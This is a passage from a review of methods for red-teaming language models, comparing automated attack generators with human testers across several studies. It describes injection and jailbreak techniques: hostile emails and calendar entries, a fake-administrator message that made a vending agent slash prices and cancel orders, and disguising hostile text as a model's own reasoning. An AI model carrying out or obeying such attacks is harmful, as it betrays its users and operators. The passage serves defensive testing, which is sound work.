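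Multiplying the terms means a high success score can't make up for a lack of novelty. For example, ignoring length, a repeat attack with a success score of 0.9 and a similarity of 0.95 earns a reward of 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045. A less effective but more original attack, with a success score of 0.6 and a similarity of 0.3, earns 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42.

Beutel and colleagues calculated the similarity between attacks from embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. This can be misleading because two attacks may use the same trick to ask for different things. For example, one pair in the study asked for satirical opinion pieces on two unrelated subjects. The researchers' full method therefore removes the part of each embedding that reflects the goal and compares what remains, which they call the style.

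| Training method | Success | Diversity | Style diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (one example in the prompt) | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Reward for success, without novelty | 0.96 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Curiosity reward | 0.69 | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Specific goals and examples | 0.89 | 0.11 | 0.31 |
| Specific goals, with a reward for overall novelty | 0.86 | 0.15 | 0.38 |
| Specific goals, with a reward for novelty of style | 0.79 | 0.14 | 0.48 |

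The success rates in the table are misleadingly high because they count any reply that OpenAI's general content filter flagged. When the researchers checked whether the reply fulfilled the specific goal, the success rate for the two novelty methods was only 3%, because the attackers had mostly learned to trigger the filter.

The results for indirect prompt injection are more convincing because the specific goal was the only measure of success. The full method raised the success rate from 2% to 35%, while style diversity fell from 0.78 to 0.62.

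### Later work on variety

An attacker can satisfy a novelty reward without finding new kinds of attack. *DiveR-CT* reported that rewards based on past attacks encourage variety at first but become less effective as training continues. *PIPETTE* (2026) later found that attackers could satisfy such rewards by rewording a few strategies. Its method keeps a dictionary of known strategies, updates it during training, and gives the attacker an extra reward for strategies that the dictionary doesn't cover.

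*CoFiBreak* (2026) also rewards varied strategies because it found that distances between embeddings partly reflect what the attacker asks for. Its attacker found 1.6 to 2.0 times as many successful strategies as the strongest competing method. The judging and diversity scoring cost about $24 in OpenAI fees per training run. The method uses a fixed list of strategies, so it can't add new ones as they emerge.

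A simpler approach is to penalise similarity to a set of reference attacks. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, a 2026 paper, tested this and found that attacks were slightly less successful on the types of goal used in training, but more successful on other types. With some settings, the penalty made training collapse for reasons the researchers couldn't explain.

*Stable-GFlowNet* (2026) changes the objective instead, training the attacker to use each attack in proportion to its reward. In the example with success rates of 90%, 80% and 70%, it would use the three attacks about 37%, 33% and 29% of the time. This keeps all three in use, but the attacker won't necessarily find a fourth. *DiveR-CT* makes this objection to an earlier method of the same type.

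In *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026), updating the target's defences during training delayed the attacker's loss of variety, but by the 24th round its attacks were no more varied than without the updates. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) argues for tracking the distribution of attacks alongside their success rate.

Someone should also read a sample of the attacks. Beutel and colleagues found that the curiosity method's attacks looked fairly uniform to a human reader, even though they appeared highly diverse by the researchers' measures.

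### Toolkits and agents

Few teams need to program these methods from scratch. Microsoft's PyRIT includes TAP and Crescendo, can convert prompts into other formats such as images or audio, and offers several types of judge. Nvidia's garak is a scanner with ready-made tests and detectors for problems such as prompt injection and bias. Promptfoo runs tests that the user defines in a configuration file. Dheekonda and colleagues note that users of these tools still have to choose the attacks, configure them and interpret the output.

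Newer systems give much of this work to an AI agent. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) describes an agent that needs only a malicious goal and a judge to check whether the target has carried it out. The agent looks up past successes and failures on similar goals, then tries injections in places such as user prompts, tool descriptions and outside content. It can also combine several injections into a longer attack.

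*Agent Hacks Agents* (2026) specifies which text the attacker may change in each scenario, such as part of a web page or file, and sets a shared budget. These limits matter when interpreting the results, because an attacker who can rewrite the email assistant's tool descriptions has far more power than a stranger who can only send it an email.

### Dreadnode's "weeks to hours" claim

Dheekonda and colleagues work for Dreadnode, a company that sells AI security tools. In a May 2026 paper, they claim that the company's agent can reduce the time needed for AI red teaming from weeks to hours. Dheekonda also helped develop PyRIT, so he knows the older approach well, but he and his colleagues have a commercial interest in the comparison.

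The user describes a goal in ordinary language. The agent chooses from more than 45 attack methods, 450 ways of transforming a prompt and 130 scoring tools, then writes and runs a Python script. Some transformations follow fixed rules, such as encoding the prompt in base64, while others use a language model to translate or reframe it. The user can inspect or rerun the script, or ask for a different attack without repeating the setup. The platform also rates the severity of each result, and a person can change the rating.

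To demonstrate the system, Dheekonda and colleagues attacked Meta's Llama Scout model with 68 goals, three attack methods and five prompt settings, one of which left the prompt unchanged. The agent ran 674 attacks, involving 7,727 trials, in about three hours without anyone writing code.

The paper reports an 85% success rate, but its own breakdown of the 674 attacks lists 401 full jailbreaks (59.5%), 20 partial successes and 253 refusals. The 85% matches the paper's 573 "findings" divided by the 674 attacks. Full and partial successes account for only 421 of these, and the remaining 152 match the number of findings rated low severity. The reported rate therefore seems to count 152 refusals as successes. Counting only full and partial successes would give 62.5%.

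The same model, Kimi K2, wrote the attacks and judged the replies, so any error about what counts as harmful could have affected both. The paper also gives success rates of 96% to 100% for the three attack methods. These rates can't be shares of the same 674 attacks, since their average would then be well above 85%.

The evidence for the time saving is weaker still. No expert carried out the same test by hand, and Dheekonda and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't formally compared the agent's choices with an expert's. They base their estimate that a comprehensive assessment would take days on their internal experience.

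The agent plausibly saves a lot of programming, especially on a bare model with a standard interface. But the three hours don't include a full human review of the results, which would take about 19 hours if a reviewer spent two minutes on each of the 573 findings.

### Common failures

A generator may learn to fool the judge instead of the target. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) uses an early scoring rule for GCG that counts a reply as a success unless it contains a phrase from a list, such as "I'm sorry" or "illegal". This rule can count a nonsensical reply as a success, and it counts detailed instructions for a crime as a failure if they mention that the crime is illegal.

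Mazeika and colleagues tested judges on random harmless paragraphs and on replies that began with a refusal but then complied. Many previously used judges handled these cases badly. Using one judge during the search and a different one for the final count is a sensible precaution. Nasr and colleagues also checked their successful attacks by hand.

The attacking model may refuse to write attacks. Beutel and colleagues used an attacker without safety training for this reason, and Diao and colleagues chose one that followed instructions well but had weaker safeguards. A team that can't obtain such a model should at least record the attacker's refusals separately. Otherwise, a run in which the attacker refused to write anything could look like one in which the email assistant resisted every attack.

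Seed attacks can limit variety, just as the reward can. If every seed attack is about phishing, the variations will probably be about phishing too. Diao and colleagues tried to avoid this by prompting the attacking model with descriptions of imaginary people instead of seed attacks. Their hardest set of prompts succeeded 82% of the time against GPT-4o and 44% against Claude 3.5.

However, those rates apply to a heavily selected set of prompts. The researchers trained a verifier to predict how many of six small models each prompt would defeat, and kept only the prompts with the top score. This saved many queries to the target models, but it makes the success rate a poor guide to how often an unfiltered attempt would work.

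Some targets have interfaces that the tool can't operate. To test the complete email assistant, the tool must send a message, wait for delivery, make the assistant read it, check the mailbox and restore everything for the next attempt. A login page, a confirmation button or a limit on incoming mail can interrupt any of these steps.

Beutel and colleagues inserted their injections directly into simulated web pages and tool results. This is a quick way to test the model, but it bypasses any filters in the real application. When a team tests the real application instead, a mail filter might quarantine every test message, and the tool may record hundreds of failed attacks that never reached the assistant. Before starting a long run, the team should send a harmless message through the whole system and confirm that the assistant has read it.

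## How human and automated attackers compare in tests

Only a few studies have tested human and automated attackers on the same targets, and their results conflict. Automated attackers did better on a public hacking website in 2024 and early 2025, but people did better in a competition later in 2025. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that a specially trained automated attacker had beaten recorded human attacks by a wide margin. The targets and the ways of counting success differed across the three comparisons, and those differences matter at least as much as the scores.

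### The Crucible study

Crucible is a free website where people attack AI systems as a game. It belongs to Dreadnode, the company that made the "weeks to hours" claim. In many of its challenges, the player tries to make a language model reveal a secret string called a flag. Players can type into a chat window or write a program that sends prompts automatically.

*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 214,271 attempts that 1,674 users made on 30 challenges between February 2024 and March 2025. Its main unit of analysis is the user-challenge pair, meaning everything one user did on one challenge. Users used automation in only 5.2% of the pairs.

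| Method | User-challenge pairs | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| Purely automated | 160 | 76.9% |
| Hybrid (some automated sessions, some manual) | 187 | 63.1% |
| Any automation (the two rows above combined) | 347 | 69.5% |
| Manual only | About 6,280 | 47.6% |

Mulla and colleagues recommend combining the two methods, with people devising strategies and programs exploring them thoroughly. Their solve rates don't support this advice, because users who combined the methods solved fewer challenges than those who used only automation.

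The rates aren't evidence against the advice either. A user who solved a challenge by hand in five minutes counted as manual, while one who got stuck and then wrote a program counted as hybrid, so the hybrid group probably had more than its share of difficult cases. The hybrid label also covers both users who gave up on manual attacks altogether and users who found a seed attack and used a program to vary it.

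Two examples from the study still make the advice plausible. In one challenge, a chatbot had access to a database but was not supposed to reveal a table called "concessions". An automated session tried 613 variations of database commands and polite requests without success. The 614th asked for "confessions" instead, and the chatbot listed the contents of the table while refusing the request. In another challenge, a player working by hand succeeded on the 12th attempt by asking the model to invent a riddle about the secret string and write down only the answer. Few people would have had the patience for the automated attack, and the manual one depended on a new idea.

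### Why the automated users did better

Users chose their own methods, so the difference in solve rates could reflect the users as well as their tools. People who can write an attack program probably know more about security than those who can't, and they may also be more determined.

Users with automation had a higher solve rate in 25 of the 30 challenges, so their advantage doesn't seem to come from choosing easier ones. Some of those comparisons, though, involve only one or two users with automation. In two challenges, about half of the users with automation succeeded and nobody did by hand. But in the most popular challenge, which 831 people tried, manual users did slightly better, at 33% against 27%.

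The researchers also had to infer who had used automation. They first labelled sessions with more than 1,000 requests, or more than 40 in a minute, as automated, and sessions with ten or fewer requests as manual. They then trained a classifier, which relied most heavily on the number of requests, and had two language models examine the sessions it flagged. Claude 3.7 identified 580 automated sessions and GPT-4o identified 881. The paper says that a session counted as automated if either model identified it as such, but its final count of 868 is lower than GPT-4o's 881.

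This procedure partly defines automation by persistence, so a program that solved a challenge on its third request would probably have been classified as human.

The difference in volume is enormous. The paper gives an average of 472.5 attempts per automated session and 8.0 per manual session. These can't really be averages per session, because 868 automated sessions of that length would contain about 410,000 attempts, nearly twice the total in the study. They fit the total almost exactly as averages per user-challenge pair:

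347 × 472.5 + 6,280 × 8.0 ≈ 214,200

So a user with automation made, on average, 59 times as many attempts at a challenge as a manual user. Across all challenges, 1.97% of attempts succeeded. If every attempt had that chance independently of the others, the formula 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k* would predict these solve rates:

| | Manual (8 attempts) | Automated (472 attempts) |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted from volume alone | 15% | Over 99.9% |
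| Observed | 47.6% | 69.5% |

Manual users solved about one challenge for every 17 attempts, and automated users solved about one for every 680. Automation's advantage was therefore much smaller than the number of attempts alone would predict, and there is no evidence here that a program's individual attempts were better than a person's.

The predictions are inaccurate because the attempts weren't independent and didn't have the same chance of success. In the easiest challenge, 28.14% of attempts succeeded. At that rate, eight attempts would give a 93% chance of solving it, and 95% of manual users did. In the hardest challenge, 0.03% of attempts succeeded. At that rate, 472 attempts would give a 13% chance of solving it, and 6% of automated users did. People also tend to stop once they have solved a challenge, so the hard ones accumulate more failed attempts. The hardest challenge accounts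 for about a quarter of the attempts in the study, which lowers the overall success rate.

Attempts by the same attacker also tend to resemble each other, so four hundred versions of one bad idea are far less likely to succeed than four hundred independent attempts.

Even so, repeating a request can be surprisingly effective. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 supposedly harmful requests, undisguised, to Llama 2 7B Chat, an older open model, and sampled 50 replies to each at a setting that makes replies vary widely. For 83% of the requests, at least one reply counted as a success. An earlier study had reported 31% for a single reply to each of the same requests, and 88% for the best of 17 jailbreak methods with about 50 tries. The two studies used different judges, so the figures aren't exactly comparable, but much of a jailbreak method's apparent effectiveness may come from the number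 of tries.

### Were people faster?

In the Crucible data, the median time to a solution was 1.5 minutes for manual users and 11.6 minutes for automated ones. Mulla and colleagues describe this as a 5.2-fold speed advantage for people, but the medians give a ratio of 7.7. The lower figure may come from a different calculation, such as the median of the ratios for individual challenges. The paper also gives a manual solution time of 167 minutes for the database challenge, although its results table shows that nobody solved that challenge by hand.

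Neither ratio shows that people work faster. Timing began at a user's first submission, so it excluded any earlier programming. The medians also cover only successful users, and people have little reason to write a program for something they can solve in two minutes. The researchers acknowledge this bias.

Most of the challenges ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo or Mixtral 8x7B, which are long out of date. The study is still a useful record of how people behave when they can choose their methods, but its solve rates shouldn't guide the choice of method for testing a current product.

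### Five hundred people against one search

*The Attacker Moves Second*, from October 2025, offers a better-controlled comparison because people and software faced the same scenarios. Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, using gradient methods, reinforcement learning, evolutionary search and an online competition with more than 500 participants. Their success rates were above 90% for most of the defences, although most of the original papers had reported rates near zero.

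The competition used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an AI agent does office tasks with simulated tools. For example, a participant might see that the user had asked about a calendar event and that the goal was to make the agent email a stranger. The participant would then write text for the agent to find in the calendar entry, and could watch the agent's reasoning and actions as it ran. Software checked whether the attack had worked, and human judges handled appeals. The organisers disguised the models' names and didn't tell participants whether a defence was in place.

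A successful attack earned 5,000 points minus the number of tokens used. The shortest successful attack on each challenge won $200, and another participant could take the prize by finding a shorter one. The organisers wanted to encourage innovation, but these rules also gave people a reason to keep trimming an attack that already worked. The prizes totalled about $20,000.

Participants produced 265 successful attacks against Spotlighting, a defence that uses special markers to separate trusted text from outside material, and 69 against MELON. Success rates varied widely between scenarios and models. On one task, 43.7% of submissions succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Flash with Spotlighting, compared with less than 1% against GPT-5 Mini with the same defence.

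The researchers could compare the participants with their evolutionary search on 29 scenarios. The targets included Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini and Meta SecAlign, an open model trained to resist injection. The search used Gemini 2.5 Pro to write its attacks and had up to 800 queries per scenario. In each scenario, at least one participant succeeded, while the search succeeded in 20 of the 29 (69%).

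The comparison was uneven because up to several hundred people tried each scenario, and a single success counted for the whole group. If 100 people each had an independent 5% chance, the group would succeed 99.4% of the time. The automated search ran only once per scenario, so it couldn't start over if it began badly. Nasr and colleagues saw large differences between runs and expect that several independent runs would have done much better. Longer runs would probably have helped less, since most stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries.

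Only three participants tried all 29 scenarios, and their results allow a rough comparison with the search. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search. The gap between the best participant and the search is about two scenarios, which is too small to rank them. People also put more effort into some scenarios than others.

The result is still a good reason to use people. A company that had relied on one run of the search would have found no successful attack in nine scenarios that at least one person could break. Nasr and colleagues also found no completely new strategy among the search's attacks. They describe human attackers as a valuable complement to automation, "at least for now".

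The automated search's success rate depended heavily on the target model. In a larger set of tests with no added defence, the search succeeded in 100% of scenarios against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 75% against GPT-5 Mini. With the Spotlighting defence, the rates were 99% and 47%. In a comparison that used only Gemini, human testers could hardly have done better than the search.

### Will people fall behind as models improve?

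A human attacker tries to outwit the target, which should become harder as targets become more capable. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues tried to measure this effect in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025), using language models in place of human attackers. They tested more than 600 combinations of attacking model and target.

The researchers first removed the safety training from 22 open models so that they would agree to write jailbreaks. These models then attacked 29 target models, including versions of Gemini, OpenAI's reasoning models and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They used four methods that imitate human tactics, including PAIR, TAP and Crescendo, on 50 harmful requests. Each method had up to 25 tries per request, and the researchers kept the result of the most successful method for each pair of attacker and target.

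Scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, served as the measure of general capability. More capable models were better attackers on average and tended to be harder to attack. Attackers did well when their scores matched or exceeded the target's, but their success fell quickly once the target scored higher.

The researchers fitted a curve to these results. They first convert each score or success rate *x* to its logit, ln(*x* / (1 − *x*)), which stretches out differences near 0% and 100%. The typical curve across targets is then:

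logit(success rate) = 1.73 × [logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score)] − 0.79

For their forecast, they gave a human attacker a fixed score of 89.8%. The formula then predicts the following success rates:

| Target's MMLU-Pro score | Predicted success of the human attacker |
|---|---|
| 80% | 64% |
| 89.8% | 31% |
| 95% | 11% |

Panfilov and colleagues tested no humans, so their result for a human attacker is a forecast about a hypothetical person. The strongest model they used as an attacker scored about 62%, far below the score they assigned to the human. Human attackers also change as they learn new tricks, share them and use better tools, including other language models. The researchers acknowledge that people can use what they discover on one harmful request in the next, which the study's four methods don't imitate well.

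A knowledge test is also a crude measure of how well a model resists attack. Four early Llama models were much harder to jailbreak than expected from their scores, probably because of their safety training. Specialised training could likewise make a model much better at attacking than expected from its score.

The general trend is believable for attacks that rely on persuasion, since an attacker's success correlated more closely with its scores in subjects such as psychology than in science and engineering. But the study covers only jailbreaks of bare models. Someone testing an email assistant might notice that it is allowed to forward messages without asking, a weakness that would have little to do with the model's MMLU-Pro score.

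Panfilov and colleagues also point out that people discovered some strategies that automated methods don't readily produce, such as rephrasing a request in the past tense or splitting it into harmless-looking pieces. Once found, these strategies worked on many models.

### GPT-Red and the newest comparison

OpenAI's GPT-Red is the kind of specialised attacker that the capability study left out. OpenAI started with GPT-5.5 and trained it by reinforcement learning against a varied group of defending models that were being trained at the same time. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues say in *GPT-Red* (2026) that this training used about as much compute as the reinforcement learning for one of OpenAI's recent production models.

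To compare GPT-Red with people, the researchers used scenarios from the public prompt-injection competition that included the hidden-deadline email. They replaced the human-written attacks with new ones written by their own models and tested these on GPT-5.1. OpenAI reports that GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios and human red-teamers in 13%.

The 13% for humans is more likely to be the average success rate of individual attacks than the share of scenarios that anyone broke. The paper describes the comparison in terms of average attack success rates. Also, in the original competition, people broke even Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model per attempt, in about a third of scenarios, so it would be surprising if the same crowd had broken GPT-5.1 in only 13%. If the 13% is an average, this comparison has the opposite bias to the one by Nasr and colleagues, where one person's success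 counted for the whole crowd.

GPT-Red could also test its attacks on the target, revise them and submit the best. It sometimes had access to the target's full record of actions, and often to the probabilities the target assigned to its words, which an outside attacker usually can't get.

Ordinary GPT-5.5 did about as well as the people when it wrote a single attack without access to the target, and much better when it could test its attacks on the target. GPT-Red, with the same kind of access, succeeded in far more scenarios than GPT-5.5. Both access and special training therefore made a large difference.

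A later test replayed the recorded human attacks on GPT-5.6. None of them worked, though the judge wrongly counted one as a success. GPT-Red's new attacks still succeeded just under 4% of the time. But OpenAI had used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, and the human attacks were written for earlier models. The test therefore can't show how well people would do against GPT-5.6 today.

GPT-Red also attacked a real system, an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. It practised on a simulation and then sent the agent a message falsely suggesting that it came from a trusted administrator. It achieved all three of its goals: cutting the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, getting the agent to order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancelling another customer's order. This is good evidence that the attacks can work outside a benchmark, but the researchers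 report no human attempt at the task.

Wallace and colleagues warn that GPT-Red isn't better than people in every respect, since people may find scenarios or kinds of attack that it has missed. One of its most effective techniques makes hostile text look like the target's own private reasoning. The researchers say this technique was new when GPT-Red found it, although another team found it around the same time. Participants in the spring 2025 agent competition had already used a similar trick. GPT-Red has also had less training on images, long conversations and jailbreaks, so its results apply mainly to prompt injection in text.

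The result is a strong reason for a company with access to a comparable automated attacker to use it on known types of injection. It is weaker evidence for a company with an off-the-shelf tool and no access to the model's internal probabilities.

### Designing a fair comparison

A company can run a similar comparison on its own product. For the email assistant, it could choose 30 scenarios, such as leaking a password or hiding a deadline, and randomly assign testers to work by hand or use an attack generator. Random assignment keeps the most skilled or determined people from all choosing the same method, as they may have done on Crucible.

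Human testers and the attack generator should have the same information about the assistant and the same control over its input. If the generator can see which tools the assistant called, the testers should see that too. Both also need the same rule about when to stop, because an attacker who moves on after one success will produce fewer successes than one who keeps going.

#### Equal cost

An equal number of attempts would be a poor basis for comparison, because a program can send hundreds while a person is thinking about one. Equal time would ignore the cost of programming and computing. Money is usually the fairest measure, provided the company counts all the work on both sides. With invented costs and a rate of $200 an hour for everyone, a budget of $2,000 might look like this:

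| Item | Manual testing | Automated testing |
|---|---|---|
| Setting up | 1 hour ($200) | 4 hours ($800) |
| Attacking | 8 hours ($1,600) | $400 in model fees |
| Reviewing results | 1 hour ($200) | 4 hours ($800) |

In this example, the "automated" side includes eight hours of human work. A company that expects to repeat the exercise could spread the setup cost over several runs, but it should also report the cost of the first run. It could also give a third group the same budget for a mix of methods, which would directly test Mulla and colleagues' advice.

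#### Repeated runs

Results vary between testers and between generator runs, so one of each isn't enough. With five testers and five independent runs, the company can compare the average tester with the average run, and the testers' combined results with the runs' combined results. Comparing the five testers' combined results with a single run would repeat the mismatch in the 29 scenarios.

*How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) describes 400 attempts by AI attackers to break into the same vulnerable computer system. By its calculations, 30 runs of each method give about an 80% chance of detecting a very large difference, such as success rates of 50% and 86%. A standard calculation suggests that detecting a difference between 60% and 70% would take about 350 runs of each method.

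Few companies can afford 350 human testers. A company with fewer can still show that one method finds things the other misses, but it shouldn't claim to have measured a modest difference in success rates. Repeating attacks on one scenario doesn't solve this problem, because success on that scenario may be a poor predictor of success on others.

The company should also record technical failures separately. In the 400-run study, the software didn't retry when Claude's servers were overloaded, which made Claude appear to complete fewer runs than it could have.

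#### The same judge, checked on both sides

Everyone's attacks should go to the same judge, which shouldn't know where they came from. Even then, the judge may make different mistakes on the two kinds of attack. Chouldechova and colleagues express the effect with this formula:

expected reported rate = (true rate × share of real successes accepted) + ((1 − true rate) × share of failures accepted)

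Suppose both methods succeed half the time. On automated attacks, the judge accepts 90% of real successes but also 30% of failures. On manual attacks, it accepts 76% of real successes and 16% of failures. The judge is right 80% of the time on both, but it will report a success rate of 60% for automated attacks and 46% for manual attacks.

Some automated attacks contain strings of nonsense that provoke confused replies, and judges sometimes mistake these replies for successes. This could easily skew a comparison with human attackers. People can correct for it by checking a random sample of verdicts on both human and automated attacks, including the failures, and estimating the error rate for each separately.

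#### Distinct failures as well as successes

An attack generator may succeed hundreds of times by exploiting one weakness. The company should therefore group the successes by cause, and count two as the same failure if one repair would stop both. A comparison might end with results like these, which are invented:

| | Manual | Automated |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 150 | 12,000 |
| Successes | 9 | 840 |
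| Success rate per attempt | 6% | 7% |
| Distinct failures | 5 | 3 |
| Distinct failures that the other side missed | 4 | 2 |

Automated attacks had far more successes than human testers, but their success rates were almost equal. Human testers found more of the weaknesses that need repair, though the company would have missed two if it had used only people.

In the 400-run study, Gemini Flash-Lite fully broke into the system in 85% of its runs, compared with 56% for GPT-4o-mini. But GPT-4o-mini took 98 different paths in 100 runs, while Gemini never reused stolen login details to get from one service to another. Gemini would be the better choice for confirming a known weakness, and GPT-4o-mini for looking for other ways in. Different paths can exploit the same weakness, so someone has to examine the successful ones before counting them as separate failures.

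## Dividing the work between people and automation

People and attack generators miss different things, which is a good reason to use both, but an organiser still has to decide who should do what. The Crucible data can't show which division works best, because the players who mixed methods chose to do so, often after getting stuck. The organiser has to ask, for each task in the exercise, who can do it well and who would notice if it went wrong.

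### The workflow from start to finish

In a mixed exercise, people choose which harms to test for and find seed attacks. A generator varies the seeds, a judge filters the results, and people check and group what remains. They use what they learn in the next round.

#### Choosing the harms

The product's owner and the red team should do this together. The owner of the email assistant knows who will use it and which failures the company could live with, while the red team knows which failures are likely. Ahmad and colleagues suggest asking, for each area of testing, "risks of what, to whom, posed by whom or what?" One answer might be that a customer's business loses confidential contracts because of a stranger who can send it email. At OpenAI, internal staff usually set the first priorities because they have seen the early test results. Outside experts then make the areas more specific or add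 to them.

A language model can list harms that the team hasn't thought of, but a person should edit the list. If the company has tested the product before, the previous list may be enough, with additions for whatever has changed.

#### Finding seed attacks

For a new product, people should usually write the seed attacks, since automated generators tend to start from familiar ones. They should aim for a handful of seeds that work in different ways. Three emails that all pose as messages from the IT department add little more variety than one. A better set might include an email that imitates an office routine, a calendar invitation with hidden instructions, and an innocent request that the assistant misunderstands.

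If the company has a powerful generator with detailed access to the target, as OpenAI had with GPT-Red, the generator may find good seeds by itself. The testers can then spend their time on parts of the product that it can't reach.

#### Varying the seeds

Trying variations of a seed attack is work for software. An engineer runs the generator, and the person who found the seed explains what seems to make it work. If the seed is an email that presents archiving as an office routine, the generator might try 20 wordings in five languages, put the instructions in four different places, and target five different messages. A person would need about 67 hours to send all 2,000 combinations at two minutes each.

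Automation loses much of this advantage when each attempt is slow or expensive. If someone has to restore the mailbox by hand every time, a tester should pick the 20 most informative variations instead.

#### Filtering the results

A program should check for any harm that leaves a clear record. For example, a mail server's log shows whether an assistant archived a message. A misleading summary leaves no such record, so a language model has to read the reply. In subjects that require expertise, both the program and the model may be unreliable, and the team should then run only as many attempts as its experts can read.

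#### Checking and grouping what remains

Someone other than the attacker should reproduce each apparent success, because attackers don't always judge their own work as others would. That person then groups the successes by cause. Software can do the first sorting, for instance by which tool the assistant misused, but two successes involving the same tool may need different fixes.

Other results are real, but nobody has yet decided whether they count as failures. After a campaign, Ahmad and colleagues ask whether an existing policy covers each example. If none does, OpenAI has to decide whether to write a new policy or change the behaviour it wants from the model. The product's owner should make that decision, though a red team can describe the case.

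#### Sending new ideas back

A person should read the near misses and odd replies before the next round. One of the 2,000 variations might fail to archive anything but make the assistant list the customer's folders. An automated judge that only checks for archiving would discard this attempt, but a tester would recognise that it could seed new attacks.

Red teamers working on GPT-4 noticed that it could encrypt and decrypt text in formats such as base64. OpenAI had not originally planned to investigate this, but the observation led it to build further tests of whether one model could encode a message for another to decode.

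### People first: DALL·E 3

OpenAI followed roughly this order with its image generator DALL·E 3. Testers explored freely and found gaps involving misleading images, sexual content and self-harm. For some of these topics, OpenAI had GPT-4 write more prompts based on the testers' own.

In DALL·E 3, a language model turns the user's request into a prompt for the image generator. OpenAI used a GPT-4 classifier to check whether this model refused each forbidden request or rewrote it enough to comply with policy. The automated check tested only the text stage, so somebody would also need to look at the images, since a rewritten prompt could pass this check and still produce a harmful picture.

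Ahmad and colleagues don't compare this method with prompts that GPT-4 wrote unaided, so their example isn't evidence that it works better. They also warn that external red teaming of this kind takes a lot of time and money, and that smaller organisations may not manage it at scale. The method's main attraction is that the automated tests start from failures people have seen in the actual product.

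### Automation first: AART

Radharapu, Robinson and colleagues (2023), in *AART*, describe a Google method in which people define the range of attacks and a language model writes them. It has four steps:

1. Developers choose the dimensions that matter, such as the type of harm, the type of text and the region. A model lists possible entries for each.
2. The developers remove unsuitable entries and decide how many prompts each remaining one should get.
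3. The model combines the entries into prompts and labels each prompt with the entries it used.
4. The developers use the labels to look for gaps.

One resulting prompt asks for tips on committing insurance fraud in Chicago, supposedly for a YouTube video.

The researchers tried the method on an imaginary English-language writing tool with users around the world. The method produced 3,269 prompts. The researchers read 120 and judged 92.5% of them good enough to use. Almost all referred to the intended region, but only 85% asked for a plausible type of text.

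The AART researchers also searched for keywords. About 41% of AART's prompts named a region on the list, compared with less than 3% in each of four existing collections, though none of those had been designed for this hypothetical product. The comparison shows the risk of borrowing someone else's prompts, but it doesn't show that AART finds more failures, because the researchers measured the prompts' coverage and quality, not how often they made a model misbehave.

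For the demonstration, Radharapu and colleagues deliberately skipped the human editing in step 2, and the results are a good argument for doing it. The model's list of dangerous and illegal activities included circuses, horse racing and landfills. Its list of text types included a stray sentence introducing "a few additional examples". A person could have removed these in a few minutes. The prompts were also unbalanced, with five regions accounting for 53.4% of the regions mentioned.

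This arrangement suits a product with many kinds of user and a fairly clear list of harms. The researchers expect it to catch common problems so people can look for rarer ones, but warn that it may miss new types of attack such as prompt injection. For the email assistant, it could quickly produce a thousand improper requests from customers in different countries, but it probably wouldn't produce the calendar invitation unless someone had listed calendar invitations as a dimension.

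### A person steering the attack live

Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026), in *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, tested a closer form of cooperation, in which software makes suggestions throughout the attack. They recruited 71 students from one course at a US university, most of whom had never done red teaming. Each student attacked a shopping assistant built on Gemini 2.5, spending 12 minutes with AI help and 12 minutes without. About half had the help first, which reduces the effect of practice on the comparison.

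Three tools, all running on Gemini 2.5 Flash, helped the students. A "Scenario Generator" proposed three attacks at a time, with a reason for each. After the conversation, a "Detector" flagged possible failures, and a "Report Generator" drafted a report. The students could edit or ignore any of this, and they decided what to send, so they had more control than someone supervising a generator that sends its own attacks.

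| | Without AI help | With AI help |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 248 | 310 |
| Successes, as judged by the students | 11 (4.4%) | 51 (16.5%) |
| Average success rate per student | 4.0% | 14.2% |
| Average number of attack strategies per student | 2.5 | 3.3 |
| Attempts rated high or critical in severity | 14% | 43% |
| Median length of report | 16 words | 52 words |

Thirty students had a higher success rate with the suggestions and six had a lower one, while the other 35 had no success with or without them. As a group, the students used every attack strategy on the researchers' list even without suggestions. The suggestions mainly widened the range of strategies each person tried, so they would probably help a company with two testers more than one with fifty.

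#### Following the suggestions too closely

Some students said the suggestions helped them get started. Six said the suggestions narrowed their thinking, and one noticed that their own attacks had begun to imitate the generator's style. But attacks that students wrote themselves succeeded 12.9% of the time in the assisted session, compared with 4.4% in the unassisted one, so they may also have learned something by imitating the generator. Asking testers to write down their own ideas before they see any suggestions is an easy way to preserve some of their independent thinking while still letting them learn from the suggestions.

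The students' acceptance of the other two tools is more worrying. They submitted 150 of the 160 draft reports without changing a word. The Detector flagged 275 of the 310 assisted attempts, and the students recorded the same type of failure as the Detector on 264 of those.

These figures are hard to reconcile with the number of successes. The students counted only 51 attempts as successful, so at least 224 of the Detector's flags were on attempts they didn't count as successful. They also rated 133 assisted attempts as high or critical in severity, although it's unclear how an unsuccessful attack could reveal so serious a failure. Some students may have copied the Detector's labels.

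The students decided which attacks had succeeded, and in the assisted session they could see the Detector's assessment as they judged. The rise from 4.0% to 14.2% could therefore reflect better attacks, more generous judging or both. Park and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that experts should judge the conversations without knowing which session they came from. Because the students had either all three tools or none, the study also can't separate the effects of the individual tools. Most of the attacks consisted of a single message, so the study provides little evidence about steering a long conversation.

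#### Looking after the attacking tools

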